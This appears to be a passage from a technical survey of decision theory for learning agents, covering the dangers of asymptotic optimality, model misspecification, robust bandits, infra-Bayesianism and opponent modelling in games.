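They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. Under this assumption, a strongly optimal agent must try every computable plan again and again in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried some plan only 50 times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the 51st attempt, then gives the highest reward forever. An agent that never makes this attempt would do worse than the best policy in that environment,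 so it wouldn't be optimal in every computable environment.

Some of these plans may be dangerous. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it tends to 0 as attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues conclude that for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose access to it. Losing access means that from some point on, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunities to make the event happen with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, they call an agent without access to it "incapacitated", because most real-world agents would have to lose many abilities before they could no longer destroy themselves. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents. The known agents of both kinds try everything even if a heaven exists.

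The theorem doesn't specify when its outcomes will occur, and losing access to an event isn't always bad. For example, a company can keep a backup where the agent can't reach it, which removes the agent's access to the event "all copies are gone" without making the agent less useful. But the theorem covers every event, so the company would need a barrier for each disaster it wants to prevent, including those nobody has thought of.

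This makes asymptotic optimality a poor goal wherever the agent can do permanent damage. The standard requires reckless experiments but doesn't count the resulting losses. It is a much weaker requirement than low regret, but it still leads agents into traps. Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable by comparison.

Returning to Bayes-optimality wouldn't by itself ensure that an agent strikes a sensible balance between learning and safety. According to a reply in the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. Cohen and colleagues instead have a mentor do the exploring, and their agent has the same long-run guarantee as the pessimistic agent.

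### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that predict only finitely many steps. For example, a program may predict 100 steps and then run forever without producing another prediction. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI has to keep them. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to everything that could happen next may add up to less than 1.

Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and earns nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that interpreting it as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. The hypothesis then stands for a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does, so the missing probability may go to any continuation.

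They evaluate policies with the Choquet integral, which extends expected utility to probabilities that don't add up. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, from b = 0 to infinity,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the hypothesis guarantees for a utility of at least b. If no probability is missing, this equals ordinary expected utility. Otherwise, it equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set, so an agent that maximises it follows maximin expected utility.

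In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the predictions have a 1/2 probability of ending before the payment. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2^t. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1.

If missing probability means ignorance, the worst that can follow is the lowest reward, 1, at every step. Action 2 then yields a total of at least 1 for certain, at least 1.5 with probability 1/2, at least 1.75 with probability 1/4, and so on. The integral is therefore 1 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.25 + ..., which equals 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that this value is higher than under the death interpretation, but don't mention that it reverses the choice. A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore hypotheses that have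 stopped predicting and rescale the remaining probabilities.

| Interpretation of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignored, with the rest rescaled | 1 | 2 |

The first two interpretations agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives the same reward as death. The death interpretation therefore depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1/3 under both interpretations. The agent that equates missing probability with death now prefers action 2, although the differences between the rewards have not changed. If all rewards are negative, such an agent may seek death, because death counts as a reward of 0.

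The ignorance interpretation avoids this problem, and if rewards are never negative, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance of what comes next doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead apply Hurwicz's rule to the same credal set. In this example it would also choose action 2, because even the worst case of action 2 is worth more than action 1.

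## When the true environment fits none of the agent's hypotheses

AIXI covers every computable environment, but no real computer can run it. A program on real hardware has to work with a much shorter list of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy point out that the physical world is much more complex than the agent trying to predict it, so an exact description of the world would be far too large for such a list. The true environment is therefore usually missing from the list, which is called misspecification. Bayes' rule still gives the agent a posterior, but it can be both very confident and badly wrong.

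### Confidence in a false hypothesis

Suppose an agent can pull an arm that pays 1 with frequency 0.45 and 0 otherwise, or take a sure 0.4. It considers only two hypotheses, that the arm pays with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.8, and it starts with equal odds. Each success multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of 0.8, and each failure does the same in favour of 0.2. If the agent sees a log of 100 pulls with 45 successes and 55 failures, the ten extra failures leave odds of 4^10, about a million to one, for 0.2. The agent now expects only about 0.2 from the arm, so it takes the sure 0.4 in every later round and earns 0.05 less per round than the arm would pay on average.

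A second log with the same results would make the agent even more confident, raising the odds to 4^20, about a trillion to one. But if the arm's success rate were really 20%, the chance of 45 or more successes in 100 pulls would be less than one in seven million. A predictive check would expose this misfit, but Bayes' rule would not, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other.

The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. If the observations are independent draws from a true distribution P, then under some technical conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses Q with the lowest relative entropy KL(P, Q). Relative entropy is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over observations y drawn from P.

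If P is among the hypotheses, the lowest relative entropy is 0 and the agent settles on P. Otherwise it settles on the false hypothesis closest to P by this measure. In the example, the relative entropy is about 0.159 for 0.2 and 0.297 for 0.8. The difference of 0.139 is the average evidence per pull in favour of 0.2, and over 100 pulls it adds up to the same odds of a million to one.

The closest hypothesis in this sense may not lead to the best actions. An agent that believed the 0.8 hypothesis would be further from the truth but would pull the arm and earn 0.45. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that beliefs settle when two hypotheses are equally close. If each pull succeeded with probability 0.5, the odds would depend on the difference between the numbers of successes and failures so far. After 10,000 pulls this difference is often around 100, which gives odds of 4^100 to 1 in favor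 of one hypothesis, but later pulls can reverse them.

In this small example, the agent could consider every payment probability from 0 to 1. That wouldn't be enough if the arm's payments also depended on the weather, other programs or the agent's own past choices in ways the agent couldn't list.

### Slower updating and agnostic guarantees

One response is to make the agent learn more cautiously. A tempered posterior raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior:

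posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) · P(data | h)^η.

With η = 0.1, the log of 100 pulls gives odds of only 4 to 1 for 0.2. This is sensible if the agent has been counting the same evidence several times. For example, if pulls come in batches of ten and every pull in a batch has the same result, 100 pulls contain only ten independent observations. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that tempering can also work well in a misspecified regression where the ordinary posterior performs badly, and they proposed a way to choose η from the data.

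But tempering doesn't add hypotheses. At odds of 4 to 1, the agent expects 0.32 from the arm and still takes the guaranteed 0.4. After 1,000 pulls with the same success rate, the odds return to a million to one. The designer could keep lowering η as the data accumulate, but that would also limit how confident the agent could become if one of its hypotheses were true.

Agnostic learning drops the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. It instead guarantees that the agent will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class, whatever the environment does. In a bandit with K arms, some algorithms have regret of order √(KT) against the best single arm over T rounds, even if an adversary sets the rewards. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 141, ignoring constants, or 0.014 a round. The bound per round shrinks as T grows, so the agent can't keep losing 0.05 a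 round relative to the best arm forever.

Such guarantees are hard to get in larger problems. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, review the difficulties:

- In supervised learning, where an agent learns from labelled examples, agnostic learning can be computationally intractable even when learning is easy if some hypothesis is true.
- In bandits, regret grows with the square root of the number of competing policies. With a million policies, a bound of this kind tells us nothing for roughly the first million rounds.
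- Infinite classes of policies can make a guarantee impossible.
- In reinforcement learning, the amount of data required is usually prohibitive.

The comparison can also mislead if the environment reacts to the agent. It typically measures what another arm would have earned against the adversary's actual move in each round, but an agent that had always used that arm might have faced different moves.

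Another option is to accept a regret bound with an extra term that grows with the distance between the environment and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires a hypothesis that is nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to work in some situations and fail in others.

### Hypotheses about part of the environment

A hypothesis is more likely to be true if it makes fewer claims. This is the idea behind robust bandits, which Kosoy introduced in 2024 as "imprecise bandits". Each hypothesis h assigns to every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis, h*, is true, but the agent doesn't know which. Each round then goes as follows:

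1. The agent picks an arm x.
2. An adversary picks any distribution P in h*(x), and may take account of everything that has happened so far.
3. The agent observes an outcome y drawn from P.
4. The agent receives the reward r(x, y).

The best worst-case value under the true hypothesis is

V* = max over x of min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

and the regret after T rounds is

R_T = T · V* − expected total reward over the T rounds.

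The agent is therefore compared with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. Suppose the agent considers the hypothesis that the arm pays with a probability between 0.42 and 0.6, which may change each round. This hypothesis is true of the arm that pays with frequency 0.45. V* is 0.42, so an agent with low regret can't settle for the sure 0.4. If the range instead runs from 0.3 to 0.6, the hypothesis is still true, but V* is only 0.4. The agent can then take the sure payment forever and have no regret, even though the arm pays more.

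Kosoy acknowledges that making the weaker assumption requires accepting this weaker notion of regret. This drawback matters less if the agent considers narrow and wide ranges together, since several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest guarantee of any true hypothesis. An agent whose hypotheses include both ranges would get at least about 0.42.

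An ordinary algorithm for adversarial bandits would also achieve this for two arms. Robust bandits are more useful when there are infinitely many arms. In Kosoy's example, a program sets the length of red and green lights at two crossings. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average traffic on the third road and the average number of leisure trips are unknown constants. But the split between beach and cinema can change from day to day, depending on the weather, the films and the lights themselves.

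Each hypothesis in this example fixes the two constants and leaves the split open. The split doesn't follow a stable probability distribution, so the usual methods for bandits with fixed reward distributions don't apply. Methods for adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms need the reward to depend on the arm in a regular way, but drivers may abruptly switch destination when a light's duration crosses some threshold. The program can still learn the two constants and find the settings with the best guarantee. If it favoured the beach road, in the worst case everyone would drive to the cinema, so the best guarantee comes from treating the two roads alike.

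### How fast an agent can learn them

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and acts on the most favourable one, much like the upper-confidence method. It repeats the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome allows it to shrink the set substantially. The regret is at most of the order of

(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T,

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with T. D_Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, and D_W is the number of independent constraints that a hypothesis places on the average outcome. R measures the scale of the hypotheses. S is the sine of an angle, and it is small if the outcomes allowed by a hypothesis only graze the edge of the set of all possible outcomes. In that case, a slight error in estimating the constraints can greatly change the worst case. The number of arms doesn't appear in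 the bound.

The constraints have to be linear equations, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to a given constant on average". Kosoy reports that the regret bounds are often poor if a hypothesis only sets a limit on the average reward and the agent observes only its reward. The agent therefore usually needs to observe something more, such as how many cars used each road.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 to a wider range of decisions. An "arm" can now be a policy for a whole episode, and the outcome is then everything that happens in it. They also improved the dependence on D_Z in the original problem from D_Z² to D_Z.

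The method for forming predictions resembles a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market odds when they conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. If the market kept making predictions that conflicted with a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would keep winning and would eventually have more money than the whole market contains. This is impossible, so the errors must be limited.

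A prediction can be consistent with a true partial hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose a hypothesis correctly puts an arm's average reward at 0.7 or more, the actual average is 0.8, and the market's prediction is 0.9. The prediction doesn't conflict with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has nothing to bet against. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

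Neither paper shows that a computer can run its method quickly, but Kosoy and Pathak provide a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case. In this case, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, and both balls may have many dimensions. The reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations. The agent starts by guessing a small set of average outcomes that the adversary can bring about. It plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward under this guess, or an arm for which the guess contains no outcomes. If the average outcome turns out to lie well outside the guess, the agent enlarges the guess to include it.

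A small guess makes the agent optimistic, because an adversary with few options can do little harm. Each enlargement increases the volume of the guess by at least a constant factor, so there can't be many enlargements. The agent may never discover some of the adversary's options, but options that the adversary never uses do the agent no harm. If the agent plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking, its regret is of the order of T^(2/3). Checking after every round and stopping early when the outcomes are surprising enough reduces the regret to about √T. For a million rounds, these rates are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra with this improvement, and say they revised the detailed proofs after AI models drafted them.

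They also show that small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions). This is a serious limitation, because the possible probabilities for a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Giving the set of arms flat faces or using a more complicated form of constraint can also make the problem hard. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. In another example, finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy, but learning is still hard.

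### Infra-Bayesianism

Robust bandits belong to a broader theory called infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. It combines credal sets with a prior. The agent gives each partial hypothesis i a weight w_i and a credal set C_i, and scores a policy π by

Σ w_i · (min over P in C_i of EU_P(π)), summed over the hypotheses.

The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses. Suppose the database agent gives a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that q, the probability of a hidden dependency, is between 0.05 and 0.30. It gives the other 0.05 to the hypothesis that any action could lead to any outcome, so every action has a worst case of −100. The scores are 0.95 × 34.4 − 5 = 27.7 for Run, 46.9 for Test and 33 for Defer. The second hypothesis subtracts 5 from every score, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the agent merged both hypotheses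 into a single credal set, every action would score −100, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

The theory also needs an update that doesn't cause the agent to reverse its own plans. The basic object is an affine measure, a pair (λμ, b) that consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant b. It gives a payoff function f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b.

An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. When the agent makes an observation, it updates each pair in three steps:

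1. It keeps the part of λμ that fits the observation, without rescaling that part.
2. It adds to b the expected utility of the branches that the observation has ruled out.
3. It shifts and rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 in every case is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 in every case is worth 1.

If L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and g is the agent's utility, the first two steps turn (λμ, b) into

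(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

This prevents the reversal in Ellsberg's urn, where hearing "not yellow" made the agent switch from "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Let b now stand for the probability of black, and let winning be worth 1. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the ruled-out branch contributed 2/3 − b to the expected value of either bet. The table shows the two extreme cases after the announcement.

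| | No black balls (b = 0) | No yellow balls (b = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight left on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight left on black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Value kept from yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Score of "black or yellow" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Score of "red or yellow" | 1 | 1/3 |

The lowest scores are 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps its bet. The third step changes nothing here. Under the usual update, an urn without black balls is the worst case for "black or yellow", because the agent ignores that the same urn would probably have produced a yellow ball and a win. The new update includes the value of that possible win.

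The agent behaves as if it had committed to its plan before the draw, so the earlier objection to commitment applies here too. To update at all, it also has to know its utility function and what it would have done in the other branches, whereas a Bayesian can update without knowing either.

### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. The program stores only the affine measures at the corners of each set, since the others can't be the worst case. The first two steps of the update turn straight lines into straight lines, so they don't create new corners. To check the program, they gave the agent a single affine measure, which should make it an ordinary Bayesian. In four two-armed bandits, its choices and regret were identical to a Bayesian agent's.

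Another test used an adversarial bandit with two arms. In each round, an unknown mechanism sets the first arm's chance of paying 1 between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second arm's chance between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. At worst, the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent averages 0.3 less per round than it would with the first arm. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain that each arm's chance is at a particular end of its range. One that is certain the first arm is better can average 0.5 less per round than it would with the second arm, if the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8.

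This is a weak comparison, because the result depends on the priors that Aryal and colleagues chose. As they acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also pick the second arm. The experiment doesn't demonstrate learning either, because the infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling the second arm even if the first keeps giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be luring the agent to the first arm. If there is no adversary, the agent may lose 0.3 a round forever, more than the misled Bayesian lost at the start of this section.

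The second test was a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor has an accuracy of α and reads the agent's policy, including any randomisation. Always taking only the closed box earns 10α on average, and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1. Taking one box is better if α is above 0.55, and with a perfect predictor it earns $10 instead of $1. In runs averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on either side of this threshold.

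The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty. Any agent that calculated the expected utility of whole policies from the same information would make the same choices. The runs show that the program can handle an environment that depends on the agent's policy, but they don't test how it treats false or partial hypotheses.

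In a third experiment, the agent had to learn which of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which did so with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the arm that gave this reward more often also had a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities to work out which arm gave the reward more often, but did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares its results with those of Bayesian agents that always picked the arm with the highest expected reward.

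| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution substantially increased its regret. Since the arms differ by 0.4 per pull, a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times.

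Both kinds of agent had the true world among their hypotheses in this experiment, so it compares caution with a bad prior and doesn't test what happens when every exact hypothesis is false. All the problems were stateless, meaning that actions didn't affect which choices came next. Aryal and colleagues note that the program handles only small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, and that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

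### Whether the worst case deserves this role

Critics of infra-Bayesianism raise an objection also made against maximin, that an agent has no reason to expect the worst from an indifferent environment. People, for example, don't plan their day around the possibility of having a stroke in the next few seconds.

Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. Its prior can include a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and if this hypothesis is true and the agent can learn it, the agent will eventually plan for that lower risk. Pessimism then applies only to what the agent can't learn. For example, if an adversary picks a coin's bias once and has to keep it, the agent can learn the bias and bet on it. But if the adversary can pick a new bias before every toss, the agent can't use past tosses to predict the next one and should expect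 no profit from betting.

An agent that plans for the worst case will also eventually earn at least about what the true hypothesis guarantees, provided that one of its hypotheses is true and it can learn all of them. Planning for the best case gives no such guarantee. This is a good reason for a company that needs a guaranteed minimum to plan for the worst case, but it won't persuade someone who cares about the average. A household robot, one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, can predict its own movements well but has only a set of distributions for what people will do. If it used the worst case, it would plan as if people were going to obstruct it as much as that set allows.

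Another defence is that few other rules allow an agent to learn. A decision rule is learnable for a class of hypotheses if an agent that doesn't initially know which hypothesis is true can do almost as well, judged by that rule, as an agent that does know, when it looks far enough ahead. Some plausible-looking rules fail this test, such as adding together the worst cases for two different reward functions. But Hurwicz's rule passes for any weight on the best case, at least in some standard environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Rules that treat Nature as a helper also seem to pass. Whether any other rules pass is an open question. Learnability therefore narrows the choice of rule but doesn't single out the worst-case rule.

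### What a partial hypothesis still has to get right

A partial hypothesis makes fewer claims than an exact one, but those claims must be true for the guarantee to hold. If the second arm in the adversarial bandit sometimes pays with a probability of only 0.2, the agent may earn less than the guaranteed 0.4. Replacing the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8 with ranges from 0.15 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 0.85 wouldn't help the agent whose arm pays with frequency 0.45, because neither range contains 0.45. A range from 0 to 1 is certain to contain the true value, but it guarantees nothing. The designer has to find claims that are true but still strong enough to be useful, and the theory doesn't provide a way to find them.

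Robust bandits also assume that the agent knows every possible outcome and its reward, so they give no protection against an outcome missing from the agent's model, such as a leak of customer records.

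## When the environment contains other decision-makers

Other agents are especially hard to include in a list of hypotheses. They may be as complex as the agent trying to predict them, and may be trying to predict that agent at the same time. In some games, the agent can avoid this problem by playing a strategy that works without predictions.

### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

By the minimax theorem, an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. If there are several equilibria, the players don't need to coordinate on one, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

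In a zero-sum game with three players, an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee a player its equilibrium payoff. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. All showing heads is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching, and so is all showing tails. Everyone gets 0 in both, but a player who shows heads loses 2 if the others both show tails. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no strategy does better against two opponents who coordinate. Jeary and Turrini (2023) note in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that which strategy to call optimal remains an open question even in very small zero-sum games with several players and hidden information.

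A similar problem arises when agents share interests. Suppose two agents each choose a data format. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 1/3, and they get only 2/3 each on average. An agent that chooses A, aiming for the best equilibrium, gets nothing if its partner chooses B.

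### What poker programs have shown

Poker programs have come close to the two-player guarantee. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would beat it by an average of less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, is far too large to solve this precisely. In 2017, the program Libratus became the first to defeat top players in the two-player version, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands against four professionals. Libratus starts with an approximate equilibrium for a simplified game and works out the rest of each hand in more detail during play. When an opponent makes a bet that the simplified game leaves out, Libratus solves a new game that includes it.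 Brown and Sandholm, in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, report that this worked much better than treating the bet as a similar one from the simplified game.

Beating people doesn't show that a poker program is close to equilibrium. Viliam Lisý and Bowling found in 2017 that several strong no-limit programs could lose more than three big blinds per hand to an opponent designed to exploit them, whereas folding every hand loses only 0.75.

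In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. It won about 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Its methods resemble those of Libratus, but nobody has proved that they find an equilibrium with six players, and even an equilibrium strategy wouldn't guarantee a result in a game that size. The evidence for Pluribus is therefore its record against those professionals, and five colluding opponents might still be able to beat it.

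### Exploiting a weak opponent

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) point out in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that a player can often earn much more by departing from equilibrium.

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors seems to play rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy, playing each move a third of the time, earns 0 on average. Always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average, but loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors. An agent that plays paper with probability w and the equilibrium strategy otherwise earns 0.25w per round on average, but loses w if the opponent makes that switch.

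There is a better compromise, which is to move probability from scissors to paper and leave rock at a third.

| Strategy | Average if the estimate is right | Worst average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with w = 1/3, otherwise equal thirds | 0.083 | −0.33 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

How far the agent should rely on its estimate of the opponent's strategy depends on how much it trusts that estimate. Michael Johanson and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the agent should assume the opponent follows the estimate with some probability c and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. In this example, the agent should play equal thirds if c is below 2/3, mix rock and paper if c is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always play paper if c is above 8/9. Damer and Gini extend this kind of trade-off to two-player games that aren't zero-sum, with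 one setting for confidence in the prediction and another for how much risk the agent will tolerate.

The agent can also use a set of strategies that very probably contains the opponent's actual one, as in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*. If the records support a probability of at least 0.4 for rock and at most 0.35 for scissors, paper earns at least 0.05 per round on average. This guarantee holds only if the opponent keeps playing the same way. An opponent could play rock too often until the agent responds with paper, and then switch to scissors.

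In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied when an agent can safely exploit an opponent in a repeated game. They call a strategy safe if it guarantees at least the value of the game per round on average. Earlier work had claimed that an agent couldn't safely depart from equilibrium. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that it can if the opponent gives "gifts", meaning mistakes that earn the agent more than the value of the game even while it plays an equilibrium strategy.

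Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because playing each move a third of the time earns exactly 0 on average, whatever the opponent plays. Suppose the opponent can also pass, which transfers 1 point from it to the agent. After one pass, the agent can play paper for a round without risking an overall loss, since it can lose at most the point it just gained.

The agent can't treat lucky wins in the same way. Suppose it plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability in one round, then plays paper in the next whenever it has won. An opponent who responds with scissors gains 1/3 on average. The agent should therefore risk only what the opponent's mistakes were worth on average. In a three-card version of poker, Ganzfried and Sandholm found that safe exploitation earned significantly more than choosing among equilibrium strategies. Against strong opponents who adapted their play,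 it also earned more than playing the best response to their estimated strategy.

In large games, the program's starting strategy is usually already exploitable, so full safety isn't possible. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a weaker condition called adaptation safety, which requires that trying to exploit the opponent not make the program more exploitable than it would otherwise be.

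### Private information and the common prior

In an auction, each bidder usually knows what the item is worth to itself but not to the others. It has to form beliefs about their valuations, about their beliefs about its own valuation, and so on without end. In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to model this. He gave each player a "type", which covers its private information, payoffs and beliefs. All the types come from a probability distribution that every player knows, called the common prior. Each player sees its own type and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the others' types are. In equilibrium, each player's strategy gives the best action for each of its types, given the others' strategies.

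Suppose two bidders have independent valuations, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the other bidder always bids half its valuation, a bid of b (up to 50) wins with probability b/50. A bidder with valuation v then has an expected profit of (v − b) · b/50, which is highest at b = v/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their valuations.

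This advice depends on the common prior. If the other bidder wrongly believes that the agent's valuation is at most 50, and that the agent bids half of it, the other bidder will never bid more than 25. An agent that knows this and values the item at 100 can bid just over 25 and gain almost 75, whereas the equilibrium bid of 50 would gain 50.

Harsanyi's approach attributes differences in belief to differences in information. That is a strong assumption, since Savage's postulates allow two rational people to start from different priors. Two AI agents from different developers also have no obvious reason to share a prior.

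### Learning to predict other learners

Players without a common prior may still learn to predict each other if they meet often enough. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about players who repeat a game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to its beliefs. If every prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth, play eventually gets arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem assumes that players can compute best responses, however complicated their beliefs are.

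Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. The best response is to use a strategy of the same kind, possibly with a different round, so each player's strategy is among those the other considers possible. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

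Adding one strategy to such a small class can mean that the class no longer contains the best response. This happens if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class that contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members.

Matching pennies shows why it is hard for decision-makers to predict each other. Anne wins if the two coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other's move with certainty, both would win, which is impossible. So at least one of them has to play unpredictably. But a Bayesian player is willing to randomise only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff.

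John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for a wide range of games, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- the players learn to predict each other;
- simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class;
- for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one whose actions the random strategy always takes with at least some minimum probability;
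- each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young identified another obstacle to learning. Suppose we change each payoff in matching pennies by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. The probability that a player's two moves have exactly the same expected payoff is then 0, so rational players don't randomise, and they don't learn to predict each other.

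Leike and colleagues avoid these results with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. A program can use it to check whether another program will output 1 with a probability above p. This can create a paradox if a program checks whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite answer would be wrong either way. But the oracle may answer at random if the true probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time here, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so there is no contradiction.

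The oracle also settles ties between moves. An agent asks it which of two moves has the higher expected payoff, and if they are equal, the oracle answers at random. The class of all strategies that programs can compute with the oracle includes every ordinary computable strategy and best responses to beliefs about the class itself. The class doesn't meet Nachbar's condition about deterministic strategies, so his result doesn't apply. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers and the oracle's answers can make two moves exactly equal in value.

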